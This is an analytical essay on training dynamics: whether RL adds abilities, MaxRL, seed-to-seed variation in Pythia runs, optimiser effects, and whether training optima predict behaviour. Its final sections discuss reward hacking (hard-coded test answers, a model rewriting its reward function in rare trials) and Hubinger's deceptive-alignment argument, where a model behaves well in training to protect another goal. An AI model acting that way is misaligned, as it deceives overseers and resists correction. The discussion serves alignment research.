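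Partial credit can also help. In some runs with very unequal starting rates, the model learned both rules quickly with partial credit and failed with the all-or-nothing reward. If the model almost never gets everything right, the all-or-nothing reward gives it hardly any signal. Shang and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues in which starting with partial credit and switching later to the all-or-nothing reward did better in that situation.

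The accuracy of a reward also poorly predicts the result of training on it. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, which are networks that predict how much people would like an answer. Reward models that ranked answers more accurately did not reliably produce better language models. Ignoring the errors that the theory considers harmless usually improved the correlation between accuracy and language model quality, but it stayed below 0.4. Predicting the trained policy therefore also requires knowing which outputs it was likely to produce before training.

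### Solutions the base model lacked

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. The training in dispute starts from a base model, which has usually learned only from text, and uses questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks with tests. If this training can reinforce only what the base model already samples, it may never reach better solutions that the network could represent.

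*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. The model's average success rate rises from 5.5% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

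In tests on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models of 7 to 32 billion weights trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In a separate training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model could.

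Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and for 24 of 25 problems at least one answer had sound reasoning. A program is also very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance. Making the trained model's sampling more random narrowed the difference but did not remove it. Yue and colleagues also tried six training algorithms, and with each one the trained model's single-attempt success rate stayed more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256.

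That shortfall does not directly measure the optimisation gap, since no one knows whether any setting of the weights would solve all those problems on the first attempt. A lower pass@256 is also not in itself a failure to optimise, because the training objective rewards only the average success rate. Distillation provides better evidence of a gap. A 7-billion-weight model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning did better than its base model at every number of attempts, whereas a model trained from the same base with reinforcement learning did not. So weights with wider abilities existed, and reinforcement learning did not find them, although the stronger model's reasoning gave distillation information that the reward does not contain.

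ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a small model for much longer than usual, reported that prolonged reinforcement learning does find solutions the base model lacked. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result. When they raised the number of samples per question from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Invisible Leash* that some questions gained a correct solution after training, but more questions lost one in the models they tested.

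*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) tests a different training method. It uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. For models from three families, both the success rate on one attempt and pass@256 rose above the base model's. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation, because the new solutions came partly from the teacher, but it is weaker evidence that a model can discover such solutions from reward alone.

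On balance, the evidence suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning in 2025 mostly made existing solutions more reliable. But no finite number of attempts can prove that a base model lacks a solution. A solution that the base model samples once in a million attempts is absent for practical purposes, and if training makes it common, it would appear new in a pass@256 comparison.

### Giving rare successes more weight

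*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggests that some of the difficulty comes from how training weights questions. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average of p, while the maximum-likelihood objective of supervised learning raises the average of log p. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p multiplied by 1/p, so maximum likelihood gives a question with a success rate of 0.001 500 times the weight of one with a success rate of 0.5.

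Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, approximate this objective with a method they call MaxRL. For each question, they take N samples and average the gradient over the correct ones only, instead of dividing by N. On average, this multiplies the ordinary slope by

(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p

With 16 samples, the factor is about 16 at a success rate of 0.001 and about 2 at a success rate of 0.5. With 1,024 samples, it is about 640 at the lower rate and still about 2 at the higher one. More samples therefore bring the objective closer to maximum likelihood, whereas in ordinary policy gradient they only reduce the noise. MaxRL learns more from rare successes, but its gradient is still zero when none of the samples is correct, so it cannot learn from a solution the model never samples.

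An experiment on ImageNet compared the two objectives on a task where ordinary supervised training was also possible. The network received a reward of 1 for sampling the right class and 0 otherwise. A basic policy-gradient method barely improved on its low starting success rate, even with 1,024 samples per image. With enough samples, MaxRL closely followed supervised training. Supervised training reached weights with a much higher average reward than policy gradient did, so policy gradient had stalled below the optimum of its own objective. Tajwar and colleagues attribute such failures to the choice of objective, although a perfect classifier would maximise both objectives.

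Their experiments with language models are relevant to the dispute about new abilities. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion weights on about 50,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on four sets of new problems. Compared with GRPO, a widely used method that samples answers in groups, MaxRL had a similar or better success rate on one attempt and kept more of the base model's range. MaxRL's pass@k was above the base model's in 7 of 8 comparisons, while GRPO's fell clearly below the base model's at large k. On school-level problems, a model of 360 million weights improved more slowly with MaxRL at first, but after about 30 passes through the data it overtook the models trained with ordinary methods. These are small models, and MaxRL requires rewards of exactly 0 or 1, so it does not apply directly to cases like the three-action example, where a mediocre answer earns 0.9.

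## Whether different training runs end in the same model

Models trained with MaxRL and GRPO could have similar success rates but produce different ranges of solutions. Two runs of the same method can also reach the same loss with different weights.

The simplest case is the earlier linear model, which has to output 2 for the input (1, 1) and does so wherever w₁ + w₂ = 2. Its output for a new input, (1, −1), is w₁ − w₂, which can still be any number. The low-loss paths that researchers have found between trained networks therefore don't show that the networks at the two ends behave alike on new inputs.

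### What path dependence covers

The researchers who defined path dependence in 2022 treated this sensitivity to training details as a bundle of properties. The main ones are:

- *Variance across runs.* How much do the final models differ if only the seed changes?
- *Sensitivity to the set-up.* Would two laboratories with the same general approach, but different implementation details, get similar models?
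- *Distinct clusters.* Do the final models fall into a few separate types, or do they spread along a continuum? If there are types, does a run return to its own type after a small disturbance?
- *Survival of early structure.* Do the circuits that form early in training last until the end, or do later ones replace them?
- *Predictability from mid-training.* Can an engineer tell from a half-trained model what the finished one will be like?

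The researchers expected these properties to go together, but called this an unproven hypothesis. Some of the properties can hold without the others. In the two-valley loss without the tilt, runs end in different valleys, so variance is high, but the sign of the starting weight already determines where each run ends. The opposite case is a network that first memorises its data and later switches to a general method. If every seed makes the switch, the final models agree, but a test halfway through training would give the wrong idea of how they all turn out. Which properties hold matters for arguments about deceptive alignment, which the next section covers.

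### Fifty runs of the Pythia models

Some of the best evidence for low path dependence comes from Pythia, a family of open language models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new copies at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for a total of ten runs per size including the original models. Each run had 143,000 updates with batches of about two million tokens, and a new seed changed the starting weights and the composition of the batches.

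Accuracy on multiple-choice tests changed in much the same way during training for every seed, except in two runs at 410 million weights, where the loss spiked and scores dropped suddenly. Linguistic information, such as parts of speech, also appeared in the models' internal representations at similar points in training across runs.

The answers to individual questions varied more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

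κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

where p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and c is the share that chance alone would produce. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 updates, perhaps because the models all started with the same wrong default answers. It then settled at about 0.5. If there are four options and models choose each equally often, c is 0.25, and a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give different answers to about 37% of the questions. The runs also seem to settle on answers of their own. After about 10,000 updates, a run's answers came steadily closer to its own final answers, while its agreement with other seeds stayed level.

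Van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict each run's final performance from statistics of its weights, such as their size and variance. For models with 410 million weights, this worked well when they used data from complete runs, and the two runs that failed had departed from the usual pattern long before their scores fell. Predictions from partial runs were unreliable until the runs had reached at least 120,000 of their 143,000 updates. Because two of the ten runs at that size failed, the method mainly separates failures from successes, so the result is weak evidence about whether subtler differences are predictable.

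A separate study, *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), tracked which kinds of text contributed most and least to learning in some of the same runs. It found that the same broad changes happened at similar stages, except in one of the two failing runs. Changing the order of the data may have mattered somewhat more than changing the starting weights.

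### Diverging predictions and falling loss

Test scores record only whether an answer is right, so they miss most of a language model's output. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that Pythia models gave to the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities:

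KL(p‖q) = Σ_s p(s) · log(p(s)/q(s))

The similarity between runs, averaged over 4,662 tokens of text and over pairs drawn from five seeds per model size, went through four phases.

| Phase | Updates | Similarity between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Up to about 16 | Hardly changes | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Rises quickly | How common each token is overall |
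| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Falls quickly | Probabilities that begin to depend on context |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Rises slowly, and faster in larger models | Probabilities that make more use of earlier text |

The loss fell throughout, even while the runs grew apart. To see how this can happen, suppose there are two tokens, x and y, and two equally common contexts. After context A the next token is x 90% of the time, and after context B it is y 90% of the time. Two models that have learned only the overall frequencies give each token 50%, so their divergence is zero and their loss is 0.69. If one model then learns context A and the other learns context B, both losses fall to 0.51, but the average divergence rises to 0.44. Once both have learned both contexts, the loss is 0.33 and the divergence is zero again.

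In the Pythia runs, only the larger models clearly returned towards each other. The smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. The runs converged well on frequent tokens and function words such as "the", and less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended less similar than they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues also saw the two later phases in MultiBERT, a set of models that fill in missing words. They warn that gradually increasing the step size at the start of training may have influenced the early phases. Their five seeds also included one of the two that failed at 410 million weights, so the final divergence at that size may be too high.

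Training runs that reach a low enough loss must make similar predictions on text like their training data. Suppose two models each have an expected loss ε above the lowest that any predictor could have. Pinsker's inequality then implies that turning one model's predictions into the other's would mean moving at most √(2ε) of the probability, on average over contexts. For ε = 0.005, this is 10%. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.25 above the lowest possible, so the limit is 71%. Real models of that quality probably agree much better than this, but their loss alone doesn't guarantee it. The inequality also gives no limit for text unlike the training data.

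### Benchmark scores across seeds

Reports on how much benchmark scores depend on the seed seem to conflict. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, writes that random starting weights and data shuffling alone can change accuracy by 2–4% between models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports a standard deviation across three seeds of 0.41 to 0.56 percentage points for two sets of models with 1.34 billion weights.

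The second figure is for an average over a suite of tests, and averaging removes much of the variation. Suppose two equally good models differ on 30% of the questions in a test, with one right and the other wrong, and each model is equally likely to be the one that is right. On a test of 1,000 questions, the difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of √(0.3/1000), or 1.7 points. A gap of 2 or 3 points can therefore come from many unrelated differences in individual answers, even when neither model is better at the skill. This is more likely for skills that the models barely have. Allen-Zhu found that models of this size could only guess on simple questions that required combining two facts.

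*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* found standard deviations of only 0.03 and 0.09 points across three runs of models with 3.33 billion weights. This could mean larger models vary less, but a standard deviation estimated from three runs can easily be several times too low.

The choice of test also affects whether an experiment gives the same result with a new seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes models trained on artificial bracket sequences before text. Across three seeds, the bracket training raised the average score on practical tests by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so someone with a single seed could have concluded that the method harmed grammar or that it helped. BLiMP scores for models without the bracket training varied by 1.6 points.

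### Batch noise when the data never repeat

Batch noise affects the route of training. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, tested whether it also affects the destination. They trained GPT-2-small on text and two image networks on pictures. In one condition the network went through a limited data set many times, and in the other it saw new examples throughout, or nearly so. (For ImageNet, ten passes with randomly altered images stood in for new data.)

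With repeated data, large batches got stuck at a higher test loss than small batches eventually reached. With new data, small batches lost this advantage. For the same number of updates, larger batches always did better.

Large batches could have done better because they led to a different solution, or because the small-batch runs followed the same route less accurately. To test this, Vyas and colleagues raised the batch size partway through a noisy run. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, shifted in time. They also report that the models computed similar functions after the noise was reduced. They call the shared route the "golden path".

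They proved a version of this for a bowl-shaped loss with noise that does not depend on the weights. With one weight and the loss ½hw², an update is

w_new = (1 − ηh)·w − ηξ

where ξ is the noise. Since ξ averages to zero, the average weight follows the noiseless path exactly. The assumption about the noise matters, because typical runs can depart from the average when the noise grows with the weight, as in Ziyin and colleagues' construction.

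These experiments are good evidence that batch noise has little lasting effect in single-pass training, which is how most language models are trained. They don't show that runs with different starting weights or different optimisers produce the same function.

### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

Mingard and colleagues proposed a more general reason to expect little path dependence. Imagine drawing random weights again and again, and keeping only the draws that fit the training set S. A function f that fits the data then turns up with probability

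P_B(f | S) = P(f)/P(S)

where P(f) is the chance that random weights compute f, and P(S) is the chance that they fit the data at all. Random networks tend to favour simple functions, so the functions that survive this selection are often simple too. Mingard and colleagues argued that SGD finds functions with roughly these probabilities, and reported a strong correlation between the two in their experiments. If that is right, one can mostly ignore the order in which a network learns things and ask only which functions random weights favour.

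In the linear model, the match is exact. Suppose both starting weights are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Among random draws with w₁ + w₂ = 2, the output for (1, −1), which is w₁ − w₂, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.41. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value, and the trained model's output for (1, −1) has the same mean and standard deviation.

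The example also shows that a perfect sampler can produce different models in different runs. The optimiser and the data order would not affect the probability of each model, but each run would be a separate draw, so runs would agree only if one kind of function had nearly all the probability. The hypothesis therefore implies that the distribution of models depends little on the set-up, but it doesn't determine how much models vary between seeds.

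### Dependence on the scale of the starting weights

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested one aspect of whether any preference random networks may have for simple functions survives training. They trained ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 scales of starting weights, from 0.1 to 2.5, and ten seeds for each scale. The optimisers all used the same low initial step size of 0.001.

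With plain SGD and batches of 128, training accuracy was above 99.5% at every scale, but average test accuracy ranged from 85.0% down to 58.6%, a spread of 26.5 points before rounding. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed the spread. With Adam, AdamW and Muon, the spread was only 4.0 to 4.7 points.

With weight decay, a model can fit its training data long before the influence of its starting weights fades. In the linear model with a penalty of ½λ(w₁² + w₂²) added to the loss and λ = 0.01, the error on the training example falls to about 1% of its starting value after 2.3 units of time. The difference w₁ − w₂, which determines the output on the new input, shrinks as e^(−λt), so it takes about 460 units to fall to 1% of its starting value.

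Das and colleagues describe several such timescales. For weight decay, the relevant quantity is λ·Σηₖ, where ηₖ is the step size at update k. For the noise of plain SGD with batch size b, it is

T = (1/b)·Σηₖ²

A larger batch also means fewer updates per pass, so for a fixed number of passes, T is proportional to 1/b². The table compares T with the measured spreads. T is set to 1 in the first row, and the comparison assumes equal numbers of passes and the same schedule shape.

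| Batch size | Initial step size | Relative T | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 1 | 26.5 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 64 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 100 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 6,400 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 640,000 | 4.5 |

The spread falls as T grows, with one small exception. Going from 300 to 5,000 passes multiplies T by only about 17, so it is unsurprising that longer training made so little difference at that batch size.

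The figure of 26.5 points is a poor guide to ordinary practice because Das and colleagues chose the low step size as a diagnostic. With well-tuned training, which included a step size of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, test accuracy was 94.2% and the spread was 0.0 points.

The step size probably also explains part of the effect. The networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size. Multiplying the weights of a normalised layer by c leaves its output unchanged and divides its gradient by c, so each step becomes c² times smaller relative to the weights. The largest starting scale was 25 times the smallest, so its first steps were up to 625 times smaller relative to the weights. The experiment clearly shows that networks with nearly perfect training accuracy can perform very differently on new images, but it is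 much weaker evidence about runs that differ only in their seed.

### Differences that appear after fine-tuning

Dodge and colleagues showed in 2020 that changing only the random seed could substantially change a fine-tuned language model's accuracy, and traced the variation to the weight initialisation and the data order. Around the same time, McCoy and colleagues found that models with similar test scores could generalise very differently.

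In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) asked whether the pretraining seed still matters after fine-tuning. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so the models had to infer its location from these statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world, while the main test mixed the two groups.

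The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Of the 278 models, 216 scored no higher than the range that Yang and Park treated as failure. Pretraining loss explained only about 17% of the variation, and the differences remained even between runs with closely matched losses. Accuracy on new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning did not reveal these differences either, since the typical model scored 0.89 on them. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for models near the boundary between success and failure.

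No particular starting weights or data order reliably gave a good model. When Yang and Park combined the starting weights of some runs with the data orders of others, a run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights or its data order would do in a new combination.

Yang and Park then looked for the cause by training two unsuccessful models to match parts of a successful one. Matching its internal representation raised their accuracy on the mixed test to 0.28 and 0.27. Training one of them to match its output probabilities on pretraining text left accuracy at 0.07, although the two models' outputs became more alike. This is good evidence that models with similar outputs can differ internally in a way that matters later. But the transfer was only partial, and they could not identify which property of the representation made the difference.

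Some early structure was also hard to undo. When no pretraining statement linked the Americas to the rest of the world, the models formed two separate maps. Later training on statements that did link them did not join the maps, and all 25 runs stayed in the failure range. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez et al., 2021) had described a related effect called "ossification", in which small models pretrained on other text could end up worse than models trained from scratch when there was enough fine-tuning data.

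Yang and Park repeated part of the work with real language models, using the ten Pythia runs at each of two sizes. They taught the models single facts about invented people and tested whether the models could combine two of those facts. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across pretraining seeds at 160 million weights, and from 0.30 to 0.54 at 410 million. The runs at the larger size include the two that failed, which may account for some of the range.

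### Optimisers that lead to different solutions

Training runs can differ in their optimiser as well as their random seed. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the choice of optimiser helps determine which solution a network finds. On a convex loss with a single minimum, a better optimiser only reaches that minimum sooner. A neural network's loss has many minima, and different optimisers can lead to different ones. They think researchers have concentrated too much on speed and should also design optimisers to produce solutions with useful properties.

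Their first experiment used a small network with one hidden layer, which learned three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. They tuned each optimiser separately and ran ten trials, starting all three from the same weights in each trial. The network trained with Shampoo kept more of what it had learned from the earlier versions, and its internal representation used fewer dimensions.

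In a second experiment, a two-layer network learned the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. When trained with Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, whereas with Shampoo it still recognised some of the earlier digits. Lowering Adam's step size did not remove the difference.

Another of their examples is an update that favours sparse solutions, in which most weights are close to zero. It multiplies each slope by a power of the weight's own size:

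w_new = w − η·|w|^β · (slope for w)

Small weights then barely move, and most of the change is in the larger ones. In the linear model, gradient descent with small steps goes from (0.01, 0.1) to about (0.96, 1.05). With β = 1, the ratio of the two weights stays fixed, and the run from the same start ends near (0.18, 1.82). Both solutions have zero loss, but for the input (1, −1) the first outputs −0.09 and the second −1.64.

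Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a methodological contribution, and tests on small MNIST networks are weak evidence about large models. Still, the general point seems right, and Li, Gai and colleagues' comparison of Muon and AdamW after fine-tuning, described earlier, suggests that it also holds for language models. It is also compatible with Das and colleagues' results, because Adam and Muon can both remove the influence of the starting scale and still reach different solutions.

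### What each study measured

Two trained networks can have the same internal structure at one level of detail and differ at another. In *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton trained networks on three simple tasks in two ways. In one, the network fitted its training data long before it generalised, and in the other, fit and generalisation improved together. The networks learned the same features either way, but how efficiently they encoded them differed by up to a factor of ten.

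The other results vary in a similar way with the measure.

| Measure | What changed between runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Batch size, single pass (Vyas and colleagues) | Curves rejoin once the noise is equal |
| Average benchmark score | Seed (*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*) | Standard deviation of about half a point or less |
| Single benchmarks | Seed (Allen-Zhu) | Swings of 2–4% |
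| Individual answers | Seed (van der Wal and colleagues) | κ of about 0.5 |
| Token probabilities | Seed (Fehlauer and colleagues) | Larger models reconverge; rare tokens stay apart |
| Test accuracy after fitting a small data set | Scale of starting weights (Das and colleagues) | Spread of 0 to 26.5 points, depending on the recipe |
| New kind of question after fine-tuning | Pretraining seed (Yang and Park) | Accuracy from 0.07 to 0.50 |
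| Internal encoding | Route of learning (Manning-Coe and colleagues) | Same features, up to tenfold difference in efficiency |

Much of the disagreement about language models comes from what researchers choose to test. Van der Wal and colleagues, Fehlauer and colleagues, and Yang and Park all studied the same Pythia runs, so the differences between their findings must come from their tests. The runs look nearly interchangeable in average accuracy, clearly different in their individual answers, and more different still when they have to combine newly learned facts.

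The measure doesn't explain everything. Das and colleagues used test accuracy throughout, but their spread fell from 26.5 points to zero when they changed the recipe. Vyas and colleagues also got opposite results on a single measure, depending on whether the data repeated. Many functions fit a small, repeated data set equally well, so other influences have more effect on which one training reaches. New data keep ruling out some of these functions, but only those that differ on the kind of text or images the data contain.

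It is also unclear how far these findings apply to the largest models. Fehlauer and colleagues' results suggest that size makes runs more alike on ordinary text, but their largest model had only 410 million weights. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten Llama-2 models, each with 7 billion weights and trained from a different seed, but the intermediate checkpoints were not public. Testing whether size also reduces the differences on unfamiliar tasks would take many full pretraining runs of a large model, each followed by the same fine-tuning.

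## Whether the optimum predicts how a trained model behaves

Predictions about future AI systems often assume that training will produce whichever behaviour would score best on the training objective. People can make this assumption without knowing anything about the training run. But a score can favour one behaviour over another only on inputs that training covers, and the Pythia runs reached similar average scores while giving different answers to many individual questions. People who study AI risk rely on the assumption most for questions that experiments can't yet settle, such as whether a very capable model would pursue its own reward, or whether it would behave well only while training could still change it.

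### Whether training on reward produces a reward seeker

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputed a common inference from the optimum to a trained model's behaviour. Many researchers expected reinforcement learning to turn a capable agent into a "reward optimizer", which Turner defines as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Such an agent would take over its own reward counter if it could, and neglect its task. No other behaviour would earn more reward, so on this view training should produce it if training reaches the optimum.

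Theorems guarantee that some algorithms, such as value iteration, reach the best policy, but only if they make updates for every state and action, including dangerous ones. A real robot that tried every action once would soon destroy itself, so Turner concludes that the theorems do not apply to realistic training.

On one view, reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. When the robot does this, its network is processing information about rubbish, bins and the position of its arm, so the update strengthens those computations. Computations about the button get stronger only if they helped to produce the action.

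Turner also answers the argument that training selects for high reward by pointing out that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent gets reward only at a red goal, and nothing else in its environment is red. Training that favours high reward then favours going to red things just as strongly. This is his strongest argument, because it holds even if training reaches the optimum exactly. He also compares training with evolution, which selected for reproductive success without producing animals that mainly pursue it. The comparison shows that selecting for something can fail to produce agents that mainly pursue it, but not how often this happens with neural networks.

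Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, agreed in his reply that gradient descent does not find optimal policies. But if one model has a lower loss than another, he thinks that is a strong reason to expect training to produce the first, and he wants anyone who disagrees to identify the specific failure. He also doubts that updates only refine what a model already does. GPT-3 started from random weights, with no computation about the meanings of words to strengthen, yet it learned to use them.

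Christiano also argued that a reward seeker could emerge without unusual exploration. Human graders make mistakes, so reward already differs from task completion at times in ordinary training data. If graders sometimes reward a confident wrong answer, a policy that selects answers by predicting the graders' reaction will score higher than one that selects answers for correctness.

Turner's answer was mainly about exploration. As the policy-gradient example showed, an agent learns little or nothing from actions it almost never takes. A capable agent might even avoid a large new reward to protect its current aims, if it predicted that the reward would change its later behaviour. Turner largely conceded the GPT-3 example by acknowledging that supervised learning is different, because the data supply the desired output.

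One objection is that an agent able to foresee the effect of an update could also foresee the reward. Model-based agents plan with a learned model of the world, and efficient ones, such as the game-playing system EfficientZero, choose plans with high predicted reward. They would pursue the larger reward as soon as they predicted it. However, they also rely on a learned estimate of how good each situation is, which can be wrong. The answer therefore depends on the algorithm, and Turner later added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a world model, such as PPO.

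Christiano is right that a general worry about local minima doesn't cancel the evidence from a lower loss. Earlier sections described failures as specific as he asks for, such as rarely sampled answers and the vanishing signal in parity, but neither of these clearly prevents a model from learning to exploit graders' common mistakes. Turner is right that a lower loss explains at most what the model does on its training data. Different computations can produce the same actions on that data and may produce different actions elsewhere.

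### What reward hacking shows

Language models have since learned to exploit flaws in their tests. A model asked to write a function may write code that just returns the answers the tests check for. People call this reward hacking, and some took it as a refutation of Turner.

He replied that the term covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well, as with the hard-coded answers. In reward optimisation, the model tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function. Turner's essay was about reward optimisation, and he maintains that nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led Claude towards opportunities to change its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

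The low rate is evidence against a strong tendency to tamper, at least in that model. It is weaker evidence about motives, because a model could act for the sake of reward without touching the reward function. Turner says no reliable test for this motive exists. He is also less confident than he was in 2022. A language model has usually learned about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen computations that already use the concept.

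Turner's distinction matters less to someone who only wants to predict what the model will write. They can correctly predict the hard-coded answers by asking which program would score best, provided that the model sometimes samples such answers. They can't use this method to predict whether the same model would rewrite its reward function, unless training includes cases where doing so would increase its reward.

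### Deceptive alignment and equal scores

A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because this helps it achieve some other goal later. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger assumes that training is demanding enough that a model must fully understand the objective to do well. An agent in the video game CoinRun, for instance, learned to run to the right because the coin was always at the right edge of the screen. Moving the coin during training would correct this, and Hubinger imagines training with enough such changes to expose every error of this sort.

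Three kinds of model could then reach a perfect score.

| | Internally aligned | Corrigibly aligned | Deceptively aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The training objective itself | Whatever the designers turn out to want | Something else, over the long term |
| Reason for good behaviour | It directly serves the goal | The model has worked out what the designers want | It keeps training from changing the goal |
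| What training must get right | Every detail of the objective | An exact pointer to what the designers want | Only that the goal is long-term |
| Extra reasoning | None | A little | Working out why good behaviour pays |

All three behave identically in training, so their training scores cannot distinguish them. Hubinger therefore looks at inductive bias. He does the analysis twice, once assuming that the path of training matters a great deal and once assuming that similar runs all end in essentially the same simple solution.

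If the path of training matters, the order in which the model learns things is decisive. Early in training, the model has some knowledge of the world and some proxies, which are rough goals such as running to the right. Improving either brings diminishing returns, so gradient descent improves both together. On hard tasks, Hubinger expects most of the early gain to come from knowledge of the world. He points out that developers use far more computation for pretraining, which mostly teaches such knowledge, than for fine-tuning.

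The model is therefore likely to learn how its own training works while its proxies are still flawed. Internal alignment would require perfect proxies before that point, which Hubinger considers very unlikely for a complex objective. Once it learns this, the model knows more about the objective than its proxies capture, so gradient descent can raise the score by connecting the model's actions to that knowledge.

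In corrigible alignment, gradient descent replaces the model's proxies with a pointer to what the designers want. A slightly wrong pointer lowers performance. For example, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees will usually follow its mother, but not if a person raised it. Hubinger expects the pointer to need a long series of corrections before it is right in every case, with each correction helping less than the last.

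To produce deceptive alignment, gradient descent only has to extend the agent's proxy goals in time, so that it seeks coins in the distant future as well as in the current game. An agent that understands training then has a reason to do whatever training rewards, because otherwise training might change its goal. Hubinger argues that after this small change, the agent immediately uses everything it knows about the objective. From then on, the content of the agent's goal no longer affects its score, so only regularisation can still change the goal.

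The argument's weak point is its claim that the change is small. Hubinger did not measure how long any of these routes is, or how the score changes along it. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to the current weights, and making the agent care slightly more about the future might not improve its behaviour until it cares enough to plan around training. Similarly, in multiplication, each partial product added little accuracy until the network had the others. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, also asks whether small steps that each improve reward could lead SGD to a schemer, his term for a model that performs well in training to gain power later.

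For the case where only the end point of training matters, Hubinger compares how complicated internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptively aligned models are to specify, and how much computation each needs. All three need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ mainly in their goals. An internally aligned model's weights must specify the whole objective, and a corrigibly aligned model's weights must specify the right pointer to it. A deceptively aligned model can have any simple long-term goal. That goal can stay just as simple as the objective gets more complex, so a bias towards simplicity eventually favours deception.

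A preference for models that do little computation works against deception, because a deceptive model has to do extra reasoning. Hubinger doubts that this will help much, because he expects developers to avoid making the preference strong. In one set of translation models, the smallest networks that fitted the training data had the worst test loss. He concludes that deception is the default outcome in both worlds, but he does not know how strongly training favors it. A preference of 10 bits would make a deceptive model about 1,000 times as likely as an aligned one. He thinks a modest intervention might overcome that, but that a preference of 10,000 bits might require a completely different way of training.

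### How strong the two analyses are

Hubinger also argues that a model with a perfect score is more likely to have some other long-term goal than an exact copy of the training objective, because there are many more such goals. Counts can mislead, though, since the number of solutions matters only if training selects among them roughly at random. In the modular-addition task, the network learned to add modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. More than 10^18,000 functions fit those pairs, and training produced the only one that gets every other sum right.

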